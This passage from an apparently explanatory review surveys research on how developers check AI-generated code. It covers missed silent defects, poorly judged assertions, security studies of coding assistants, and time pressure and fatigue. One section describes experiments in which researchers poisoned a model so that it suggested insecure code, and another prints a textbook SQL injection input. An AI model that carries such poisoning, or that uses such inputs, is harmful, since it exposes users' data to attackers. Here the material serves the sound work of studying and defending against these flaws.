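When a silent defect came immediately after a blatant one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When the agent completed one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes developers check more carefully again, and that a single success may be enough to undo this effect. They call this "suggestive rather than conclusive" because only six people contributed the 11 tasks with a success in between.

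Participants who met the silent defect before that round's blatant one fixed it about 40 percent of the time. If a failure raised the catch rate only temporarily, the rate should climb above 40 percent and then sink back toward it. It rose only to 50 percent and then fell to 9, which a temporary rise cannot explain. The six people may have been weaker programmers, or chance may have played a part. A success straight after a failure may also be especially reassuring, but the experiment was too small to show it.

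Overall, participants caught silent defects no more often after a blatant one in the same round than before it. The comparison is less clean in the second round, because everyone had already met a blatant defect in the first. It seems safe to conclude only that a failed check draws attention to the code that failed. The experiment almost guaranteed this, because nobody could hand in the function until the checks passed.

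### Judging a single line

An agent's code can be hundreds of lines long, and some researchers have proposed giving developers something shorter to check. One option is an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition that should be true is false. An AI tool could write assertions about what a function's result should look like, and a developer could review those instead of the whole function. This works only if developers can tell good assertions from bad ones.

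In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge ten AI-generated assertions each. For each assertion, participants saw a short function, a description of what it should do, and the assertion about its result. They had to assume that the function was right and say whether the assertion described it correctly. They identified 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones.

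The assertion with the largest gap concerned a function that takes two lists and returns the numbers they have in common, sorted and without repeats. With the variables renamed for clarity, the faulty version reads:

```
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
                         if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The line builds its own list of common numbers and compares it with the function's result. The last condition removes nothing, although it appears to remove repeats. It counts how often a number occurs in the function's result, where every common number occurs exactly once.

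Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a list with a single 1. The assertion then builds its own list from the first one. It keeps both 1s, because 1 is in the second list and occurs once in the result, and drops the 2. Its list of 1, 1 does not match the result, so the program stops even though the function was right.

Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this version recognized that it was wrong, while 92 percent recognized the correct version as correct. The function's description included two examples, but neither has a repeated number in the first list, so the faulty assertion passes both. As with the billing function, rerunning the supplied examples would have reassured developers without revealing the defect.

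Participants could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, even though the 49 percent is about what guessing would produce. They called 74 percent of the correct assertions correct and 51 percent of the incorrect ones. If they had been unable to tell the two kinds apart, these percentages would have been the same. Their ability to discriminate was weak, and they tended to say "correct". In the standard model from signal detection theory, which separates ability from this tendency, people with the same ability and no such tendency would have judged about 62 percent of each kind correctly. Removing the tendency would therefore have made participants equally accurate on both kinds, but not much more accurate overall.

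The tendency also varied. For a function that matches parentheses, 82 percent rejected the faulty assertion, but only 18 percent accepted the correct one. Something about that task made people doubt both assertions, so they were not simply approving whatever the AI tool had written.

Participants' confidence again had little relation to whether they were right. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they had judged it correctly.

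Some assertions came with an English comment that matched the assertion exactly, left out one of its conditions, added one, or did both. Kaufman and Murali had expected these explanations to help, but even exact comments brought no statistically significant improvement over having no comment. Participants who saw a comment with a missing condition judged 54 percent of the assertions correctly, compared with 63 percent for those who saw no comment, though the researchers treat that difference as anecdotal. Accuracy was statistically significantly lower with these incomplete comments than with exact ones.

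The incomplete comments also raised people's average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 without a comment. An explanation that omits a condition is often shorter and easier to follow than the line it describes, so a reader may feel that they have understood the code when they have only understood a simpler version of it.

Unlike a silent defect in a function, the faulty assertions in this experiment reject correct results, so a developer who missed one would eventually get a false alarm. The assertions also came from older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer tools probably write fewer faulty assertions, but that would not make the remaining ones easier to spot.

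### Trust in AI, or the difficulty of finding a fault?

Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations for the gap. People may be inclined to accept what an AI tool writes, or it may be harder to see that a logical statement is wrong than to confirm that it is right.

An older experiment supports the second explanation. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of formal rules for robots playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. Participants chose among three answers and were right 45 percent of the time. They did much better on rules that worked than on rules that allowed a loss, and their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong. This is very close to the result for AI-generated assertions, although the task, as Siu and colleagues describe it, did not present the rules as an AI's work.

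This pattern can arise without trust. To show that a rule is faulty, a person must find a case where it fails. Someone who looks for such a case and finds none will usually answer that the rule is fine. That answer is correct when the rule is good and wrong when it is bad, no matter who wrote the rule.

In a smaller study by Kaufman and Murali, ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they rarely began by searching for failures. They thought an assertion was wrong in 29 cases and used a failing example in 18 of them. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected the assertion was wrong and used the example to confirm it. People who see nothing suspicious on a first reading may never construct the failing example that would change their minds.

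### Lack of effort or lack of skill

If people miss defects because they don't try hard enough, changing deadlines, incentives and reminders should help. But more time on the same generic checks will not help much if they don't know what to look for.

Some evidence suggests that effort affects whether developers catch defects. Participants in the assertion experiment averaged 123 seconds when they correctly rejected a faulty assertion and 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. For correct assertions, right and wrong judgments took similar amounts of time. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) recorded how students used a completion tool that also gave them questions to check their attention. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on the questions, and those who spent longer on the suggestions did better. This is a correlation, and students who struggle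 with programming may both accept more code and answer fewer questions correctly. In the silent-defect experiment, one participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem to need as much effort.

The improvement between rounds also suggests that participants had not reached the limit of their skill in the first round. The same people nearly doubled their catch rate after perhaps an hour more practice at most.

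Other results are hard to explain by laziness. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class conflicts task, compared with 6.1 minutes on billing, yet only one in twelve fixed the defect. In nine tasks, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but either didn't recognize the problem or couldn't repair it. Participants who were more proficient in Python also fixed more silent defects. The 23 tasks with only generic checks are consistent with either explanation, since a person might ask an agent to check its work to save effort or because they don't have a better idea.

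Paying people for correct answers tests the effect of effort more directly. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each correct answer and an extra $25 to the best performer. Accuracy was still only 45 percent, though they had no unpaid group for comparison. *A laboratory experiment on using different financial-incentivization schemes in software-engineering experimentation* (Bershadskyy, 2025) compared payment schemes. Participants looked for three seeded defects in a short Java program, with no AI involved. Some received a fixed €10, and others received payments that depended on their performance. There was no statistically significant difference in how accurately the groups found bugs. This is evidence against a large effect of effort, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

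On balance, developers missed defects mainly because their checks were poorly targeted. Only 6 of the 43 misses came from people who did nothing beyond the required minimum, so requiring everyone to do some additional checking would have left most of the defects in place. Asking developers to find an input for which the code gives the wrong answer would be more specific, but none of these experiments tested such a prompt.

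### What reviewers miss without AI

Whether any of this is automation bias depends on how the same people would have done without the tool. Dissanayake and colleagues did not include human-written code, so the nearest comparison is research on ordinary code review.

In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 people reviewed a change that covered five Java files and contained two seeded defects. The reviewers did not know about the defects, and no AI was involved. One defect was another boundary error. According to the documentation directly above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code checked for levels above 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. Fifty-two reviewers found this defect. Fifty found the other, which made the program miscalculate shipping to the UK, and 30 found neither.

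Reviewers also caught the discount error more often when its file came first (34 of 56 reviewers) than when it came last (18 of 50). They spent less time with the last file on screen, which suggests that their attention declined before the review ended.

Overall, reviewers caught each of the two defects a little under 50 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent in the silent-defect experiment. This difference doesn't establish an effect of AI, because the defects, languages and people all differed, and Fregnan and colleagues excluded participants who left no comments and spent less than ten minutes on the review. The difference of about ten percentage points is also much smaller than the range between tasks within the silent-defect experiment, from 8 to 75 percent. The result does show that reviewers can miss about half of the planted defects with no AI involved.

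The silent-defect experiment cannot show that participants would have caught the errors without the tool's influence, because it had no group that checked the same defective functions believing a colleague had written them. Khojah and colleagues made this kind of comparison, with and without an AI label, but measured where reviewers looked, not how many defects they found. Combining the two designs would separate the influence of the AI tool from the difficulty of the code.

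Short tasks with seeded defects also lack the long run of steady performance that made participants complacent in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment. The coding agent in the silent-defect experiment was wrong in four of its six tasks, and two of those failures were impossible to miss. Participants also wore recording glasses and learned halfway through how they had done. None of the six silent defects was an obvious security flaw, which a reviewer might find only by thinking like an attacker. At work, a developer may accept dozens of correct changes before a bad one arrives, and no results screen shows them what they missed. The experiment may therefore overestimate how often a developer would catch the same defect at work, although higher stakes and familiar code would make developers more likely to catch it.

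## Does relying on an assistant lead to less secure code?

Controlled experiments do not show that AI assistants generally make people's code less secure. A well-known 2022 study reported that people using an assistant wrote less secure code, but another from the same year found little difference, and two from 2026 found no statistically significant difference. However, people often accept insecure code when an assistant suggests it, so the security of their code depends heavily on the quality of the suggestions.

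### Why ordinary checks miss security flaws

Customers would soon report the last-day error in the discount function, but a security flaw can stay in a working program for years because it causes harm only when someone attacks the program.

Suppose the online shop needs a function that looks up a customer's orders by email address. Many databases take instructions in a language called SQL, and an assistant might build the instruction by joining pieces of text:

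```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

If a customer types `ana@example.com`, the database returns Ana's orders. An attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the email address early, so the database reads the rest as part of the instruction. It then looks for orders where the email is blank or where 1 equals 1, which is all of them, and the attacker gets every customer's orders. Security specialists call this SQL injection. The safe form passes the address separately:

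```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = ?"
db.execute(query, (email,))
```

Now the database handles anything the customer types as an email address and never as an instruction.

The two versions return the same result for nearly every non-malicious input. An address with an apostrophe would break the first version, but that may be the only sign of the flaw in ordinary use. A test that looks up Ana's orders passes with both versions. To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to recognize the pattern or try an input that no customer would type. The written requirements may not help either. The brief in the silent-defect experiment at least mentioned refunds, but people who request an order lookup seldom specify that it must not return other people's orders.

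### Two early studies that disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the other 14 to work without one. Both groups could search the web.

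| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify the sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in the language C | 21% | 14% |

Assistant users did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they gave their own answers higher average security ratings. One participant received message-signing code that would not run, fixed it, wrote tests, and submitted it when they passed. The code was insecure, but the participant had checked only whether it worked.

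The study's evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. After the researchers adjusted for programming experience, security training and student status, the overall difference had a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 5.6% of the time. None of the adjusted differences on single tasks was statistically significant after correction for testing several tasks at once.

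The database result also differs between the paper's text and its results table. According to the text, 36 percent of assistant users wrote code open to SQL injection, compared with 7 percent of the others (p = 0.041). But the table classifies 21 percent of the others' answers as insecure, which the paper defines for this task as open to injection. That group had only 14 people, so the two figures correspond to one person and three. If three is right, the p-value rises to about 0.3.

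Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less cause for concern. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 C functions for a shopping list, and randomly gave half of them a completion tool based on a smaller Codex model. C makes programmers manage memory themselves, and a mistake such as writing past the end of a reserved block of memory can let an attacker take control of the program.

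Functions that compiled (could be translated into a runnable program) averaged 2.21 severe flaws in the assisted group and 2.09 in the unassisted group. Per line of code, the assisted group had slightly fewer. Sandoval and colleagues then tested whether assisted students wrote at most 10 percent more severe flaws per line than unassisted students. The evidence supported this for code that compiled (p = 0.04) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for code that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). This kind of test can rule out a large increase in flaws but not a small one.

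The students' checking seems to have made little difference. The researchers also had a model write five complete solutions by itself. These averaged 2.02 severe flaws per function, about the same as the solutions from students who could reject or repair its suggestions. In the assisted group, code from suggestions made up 34 percent of the lines and contained 36 percent of the flaws.

Both studies relied mainly on students, so the participants do not explain much of the disagreement. The tasks probably explain more. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks required knowing about a safe method, such as a suitable encryption library. Someone without an assistant might find that method while reading documentation, and the researchers suggest that assistant users were less likely to look for it. In the shopping list task, the most common mistake was failing to check whether a value was missing, and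 students made it often with or without help. Perry and colleagues' one C task also showed no clear harm from using an assistant.

The studies also differed in what they tested. Perry and colleagues looked for any difference, with a control group so small that each person counted for seven percentage points. Sandoval and colleagues tested whether the harm stayed below a limit. Both sets of results would be compatible with a modest harm on some tasks.

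### When researchers corrupt the assistant

Neither study controlled what the assistant suggested, so some participants may never have seen an insecure suggestion. To avoid this, in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) altered a model so that it gave insecure code for the tasks in their experiment. They didn't tell participants about the change or the real purpose of the study. The 30 participants were professional developers with an average of ten years' experience. Ten requested whole pieces of code from the corrupted model in plain English, ten used it as a completion tool, and ten had no AI tool.

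Participants had to encrypt social security numbers, look up student records in a database, and run a system command to find a website's internet address. The table shows how many people's code had each flaw. One person without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

| Flaw | Requested code | Completion tool | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption key | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 9 |
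| Weak encryption method | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Unsafe system command | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Apart from that one unfinished task, all the code worked.

On the database task, all nine people who requested code and ended up with the flaw had used the corrupted suggestion, but nine of the ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake, so this isn't strong evidence of automation bias. The choice of encryption method is better evidence. Eight people took the weak method from the tool, while only one of nine chose a weak method without it, so most of the eight would probably have avoided the error on their own. This is close to a commission error in the strict sense. The groups were small, though, and no group used an uncorrupted assistant, so the experiment shows how people respond to bad suggestions but doesn't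 show how an ordinary assistant affects their code.

Developers who distrust an assistant may still use its insecure code. In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), a classroom experiment with another corrupted model, 31 students said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them submitted the insecure code. The other three were the only students in the class who avoided it, and two of them had asked for a secure encryption method in their prompts.

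### Do the early results hold for newer assistants?

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger experiment in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They recruited 159 people through the freelancing site Upwork to build part of a web application with user accounts, and asked them all to pay attention to security. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another used the paid version, and a third used no AI. Each working submission earned a point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

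The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant, but they lean toward a benefit. Gemini users did best on flaws with a well-known remedy:

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Forged requests from another website | 96% | 93% | 96% |

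The last row refers to an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Hardly anyone defended against it, and only four of the 159 participants mentioned trying to. The groups' average ratings of their own code's security differed by at most a quarter of a point, so the extra confidence that Perry and colleagues found among assistant users barely appeared here.

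Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail account with permission. Nobody wrote a fully secure solution to either. All 44, for example, left out a check that the server's certificate carried the right name. Because everyone failed both with and without Copilot, the study cannot show whether Copilot lowers the chance of a fully secure solution. Mousavi and colleagues also compared particular mistakes and found no significant differences. Most participants believed their code was secure, and Copilot had no significant effect on that belief.

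The researchers had said that they would evaluate security, yet only two participants deliberately raised it in their prompts. The researchers later reopened 38 of the chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to "security best practices". It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings and 42 percent of the missing name checks. On the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the missing protections. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a similar gap between writing and reviewing. When models reviewed 89 pieces of their own vulnerable code, they recognized 70 as vulnerable. Because the test included no safe code, it does not measure how often the models would wrongly flag safe code as vulnerable.

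Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 14 professional engineers about security and then watched them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, few if any mentioned security in their first prompt. (The paper says in one place that nobody did and in another that 12 of the 14 did not.) Two engineers caught a problem that the task had not pointed out. One read the generated code and saw that it took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The study had no comparison group, and one engineer said they would not have been satisfied with the same result at work.

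The 2022 finding of harm has therefore not held up as a general rule, and insecure code and misplaced confidence are common with and without AI. These results will also become less relevant as tools change. The Copilot experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Jost and colleagues do not say which Gemini models their participants used. Neither experiment tested a coding agent that edits a whole project, which is how many developers now use AI.

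### Three rates that people confuse

Suppose an assistant writes 100 database queries and 20 of them are open to injection, a flaw rate of 20 percent. Developers accept 16 of the 20, so their acceptance rate for flawed code is 80 percent. Later reviews and automatic scans stop 10 of those 16, and the other six reach users. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the assistant made the product less secure, because that depends on how many of the 100 queries the developers would have got wrong by themselves.

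The most familiar figures measure how often models write vulnerable code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early test in which about 40 percent of 1,689 programs from Copilot were vulnerable. It also cites a later test, BaxBench, in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the working server programs that models wrote. The early test used situations chosen because they invite dangerous mistakes, so its 40 percent figure does not apply to everyday code.

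The flaw rate also depends on the code already in the project. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested recent agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on identical tasks in real C and C++ projects. They produced secure results 35.4 percent less often on average when similar existing code was insecure than when it was secure. A flaw that a developer accepts today can therefore make an agent's later suggestions less secure.

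In an experiment by Oh and colleagues, 70 to 90 percent of participants who requested whole pieces of code ended up with the insecure suggestion, depending on the flaw, compared with 30 to 40 percent of those who used a completion tool.

The number of flaws that reach users is the hardest to measure, and most studies count flaws in shared code instead. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites a study that found weaknesses in 29.5 percent of Python snippets and 24.2 percent of JavaScript snippets generated by Copilot in public GitHub projects. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 files attributed to AI tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) gives a rate of 12.1 percent from that scan, but does not make clear whether the rate covers all the files or only those in Python. Much public code never runs in a product,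 and a scanner that looks for known patterns can miss a flaw like the one in the profile editor.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced flaws that a scanner could detect at about 3.8 times the rate of commits that people wrote alone. Part of this gap may reflect when developers choose to leave everything to an agent. They may do so more often in throwaway projects, or when they care less about security.

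The share of applications with at least one vulnerability is a poor measure of AI's effect on security when nearly every application has one. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* cites an audit of 200 complete applications built mostly by AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90 percent of them. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, 96 percent of the working submissions from people without AI had the same type of vulnerability, to forged requests.

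An assistant can also increase the amount of insecure software in use without raising the flaw rate, because more of the code works. In Mousavi and colleagues' Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the programs was fully secure, so the Copilot group produced twice as many insecure programs that could have been released.

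## What makes a developer check more or less?

Of the proposed reasons developers check less, time pressure has the best experimental support. Developers on a tight deadline hand more of their work to AI tools and reuse more of the output unchanged. Developers say they check less when the stakes are low or the tool has been doing well, but hardly anyone has tested these claims in experiments with code.

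| Cause | Likely effect on checking | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Less | An experiment with developers, which measured reliance on AI and not checking itself |
| Mental load and fatigue | Probably less | Experiments on load and fatigue, which did not measure the checking that followed |
| High stakes | More, by developers' own account | Interviews and surveys |
| Personal accountability | More, if the person feels it | Interviews with developers, and experiments with pilots and students |
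| A large change | Less care per line | Surveys, and a code review experiment without AI |
| Unfamiliar code | Less reading and more trust in tests | Surveys and interviews |
| Fluent presentation | Less | Interviews, and an experiment on code comments |
| The tool's past success | Less | Interviews, and experiments on other kinds of automation |

### Time pressure

Checking code takes time now, while the bug it might prevent would cause trouble later, perhaps for someone else. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish the task. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless".

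In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Five people from each group worked on each of four applications. Software recorded their clicks, keystrokes and screens, and a language model turned each recording into a list of steps, such as writing a prompt or testing a timer in the browser.

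The offloading score estimates the share of a task's steps that the AI tool saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

Here n is the number of steps the researchers observed, and m is the number they estimate the task would have taken without AI. Suppose a developer finishes a feature in six steps, four alone and two with an AI tool. If each AI-assisted step would have taken three steps by hand, the feature would have taken 4 + 6 = 10 steps without AI. The score is (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4, so the tool saved 40 percent of the steps.

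The one-hour group had a mean score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018), and scored higher on all four applications. It reused the tool's output with little or no change in 25.6 percent of interactions, compared with 11.9 percent for the four-hour group. The two groups rated their mental load almost equally, so asking them about effort would not have revealed the difference.

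The number m is simulated, because nobody repeated the task without AI. For each AI-assisted step, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote the steps that an average user might have taken instead. Human raters found more than 85 percent of a sample of these steps plausible. But the estimate does not account for individual skill, so it is the same for a freelancer who might have typed a database query from memory and one who would have needed an afternoon of reading.

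The score also measures checking only indirectly. If the developer in the example takes two more steps to test the feature by hand, both n and m rise by two and the score falls to (12 − 8) / 12, or 0.33. Taking two more steps to choose colors would lower it just as much. The doubling of direct reuse is closer to evidence of weaker checking, though someone can read code carefully and then use it unchanged. The researchers seeded no defects, so we don't know whether the hurried group let more errors through.

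Padmakumar and colleagues chose time pressure because earlier research on other tasks had found that it increases reliance, and they wanted to see whether their score would detect this. If the groups had scored the same, the researchers might well have blamed the score. The result is therefore better seen as agreeing with the earlier research than as an independent test of it.

After the task, participants answered ten questions about how their program worked. People with higher offloading scores understood their code slightly less well, but the correlation was only −0.145, too weak in a group of 40 to distinguish from no relationship. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people who had offloaded a lot and still answered well. That is weak evidence, since removing people who contradict a pattern makes it look stronger. The cluster does show that people can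 offload many steps and still learn how the result works. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning the work back and forth with the tool.

AI tools may also create time pressure. In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a software professional said that their bosses now expected everything much faster and were "giving me more work to do in less time". Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes research at one U.S. technology company, where employees took on more tasks, worked faster and worked longer hours after adopting AI, though the company did not require them to use it.

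Without such demands, people may spend the saved time on checking, so whether a faster tool leads to more or less checking may depend largely on who decides how to use that time. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers with AI finished the earlier stages of a task sooner and had more time left for verification and debugging. Of the 16 who had the AI tool write the code, 11 spent the verification stage examining it by hand.

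### Mental load and fatigue

Checking a function is tiring because a developer has to keep in mind what it should do, what it does and which inputs might expose a difference. A tired developer may settle for an easier check. Researchers have found that working with AI can add load or fatigue, but they have much less evidence that either reduces checking.

In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people work on three Python tasks. They compared working without AI to three ways of using the same language model: suggestions in the editor, a chat window and a structured form of prompting. AI reduced the immediate workload, and people finished faster with more correct code, but stress and fatigue still rose over the session.

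To find out why stress and fatigue rose, the researchers combined several recorded signs of checking and repair into a measure of verification load: failures, the time before the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switching. This measure statistically explained part of the rise. It can't show whether the load came before the stress and fatigue, because a tired programmer also pauses more and makes more mistakes to repair. The experiment was mostly a single session with a small follow-up the next day, so the results may not apply to months of such work.

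People may not notice the extra mental load. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java code, three of them with access to Google's Gemini chatbot. Every few seconds, a small motor on the student's shoulder or arm buzzed, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower presses suggest that reading the code takes more attention.

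The students pressed the button 11.2 percent more slowly on the tasks with AI, but their ratings of difficulty did not differ reliably between tasks with and without it. They were still 6.9 percent slower during the quiz after the AI tasks, when they no longer had the chatbot. They understood the code no better, averaging 3.22 out of 4 on the quiz after tasks with AI and 3.23 after tasks without it. Many students got full marks, so the quiz could not have detected much benefit.

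Another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues recorded brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate while students at an Italian and a Danish university programmed with and without AI. With AI, a ratio of two kinds of brain wave was lower only in the first task, and students blinked more only in the second. The researchers take both as signs that students were less mentally engaged. The skin and heart measurements showed no clear difference with and without AI.

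The two results may be compatible because the students were doing different work. White and colleagues gave everyone finished code to read, so the chatbot was one more thing to manage. In the study by Burelli and colleagues, the tool wrote some of the code. AI may therefore make writing code less demanding but reading it more demanding, and reading is a larger share of the work for developers who use agents.

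Neither experiment tested whether extra load made students miss defects. The nearest evidence is a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Sixty-three percent found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, and some of these demands were associated with approving code the developer didn't fully understand. Either could cause the other, since a developer who approves code without understanding it will find the next change harder to follow. People also pay less attention to prompts they have seen many times, which matters most when agents request permission often.

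### Stakes and accountability

Checking is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. Developers say they take this into account, including those Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, and 65 percent wanted an agent to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

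Other answers in the same survey suggest that the stakes matter less in practice. Respondents rated how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task. For security and compliance work, 39 percent gave agents high autonomy, compared with 51 percent for documentation, a small gap for tasks with such different risks. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of task for only 2.1 percent. Respondents gave agents high autonomy most often for testing (53 percent), although many later checks depend on the tests being good.

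The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving agents' actions without close review more often than other respondents did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. This doesn't necessarily mean they were less careful. Someone who works on medical software may have a stricter idea of "close review", and so admit more often to falling short of it. Respondents working on safety-critical systems may also receive more requests for approval.

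Experiments that pay people for correct answers come closest to testing the effect of stakes. Bershadskyy found that performance pay had no statistically significant effect on how accurately people found bugs, but offering a few euros is a poor test of how people check code when a mistake could bring down a company's website. No experiment described here gave developers the same generated code and told some it was for a prototype and others it was for a live payment system.

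A developer whose name is on a change will have to answer for its mistakes, however much harm they do, and so has a personal reason to find them first. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company that had begun adopting AI a year earlier. They describe professionals who worked to understand generated code well enough to answer for it. This extra checking caused anxiety and mental load, which company pressure to adopt AI made worse. If fatigue weakens checking, then making developers accountable without giving them time could undo some of the extra checking that accountability encourages.

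Choudhuri and colleagues' survey of 448 Microsoft developers, which Wu and colleagues cite, fits with these interviews. Developers accepted less AI autonomy on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome and more on demanding tasks, which are often the hardest to check.

Experiments outside programming suggest that telling people they are accountable may not be enough to make them check more. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' study of pilots, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots feel more responsible.

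Students responded more than professional pilots to imposed accountability in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. The researchers gave 52 undergraduates an automated aid for identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. Pilots may respond less because they already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter can add little, while undergraduates in a laboratory have nothing at stake until the experimenter makes them accountable. Working developers probably fall between the two groups.

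### Size, familiarity and presentation

Larger changes take longer to read, and the reader must also keep track of how the parts fit together. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked at a 25-line passage labeled as AI-generated for about 40 seconds. At that pace, reading a 1,000-line change would take nearly half an hour, not counting any time spent running the code. A developer without that much time may look at a few functions and check that the program works.

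In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 percent found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the same complaint in practitioners' blog posts and online discussions. The review study by Fregnan and colleagues, which involved no AI, adds experimental support. Reviewers caught an error less often when its file came last than when it came first. Attention can therefore fade within a five-file change, though the study varied the file's position, not the size of the change.

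Large changes can also make reviewers more wary. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers paid more attention to whether a pull request was unnecessarily large or complex when it contained a lot of AI-generated code. They might then ask for a smaller change, which would help the next reviewer, but noticing the size doesn't help them find an error in the large change if they review it anyway.

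Checking code takes less effort when the developer already knows the codebase. A developer who knows the online shop's code will remember that staff discount codes never expire, while a newcomer would have to discover this before thinking to test it. Wu and colleagues found that 59 percent of developers considered it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, a higher share than for any other supervision activity. They also cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. O'Brien and colleagues cite a broader finding that people rely on an AI more when its output takes more effort to check.

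Together these findings suggest that developers may check least thoroughly where they are least able to spot an error by eye. A senior engineer in a new codebase, though, has general expertise but lacks knowledge of that project. Familiarity can also mislead developers. Engineers told Bappy and colleagues that AI tools repeat recognizable patterns, which can make a suggestion feel reliable just because the developer has seen others like it.

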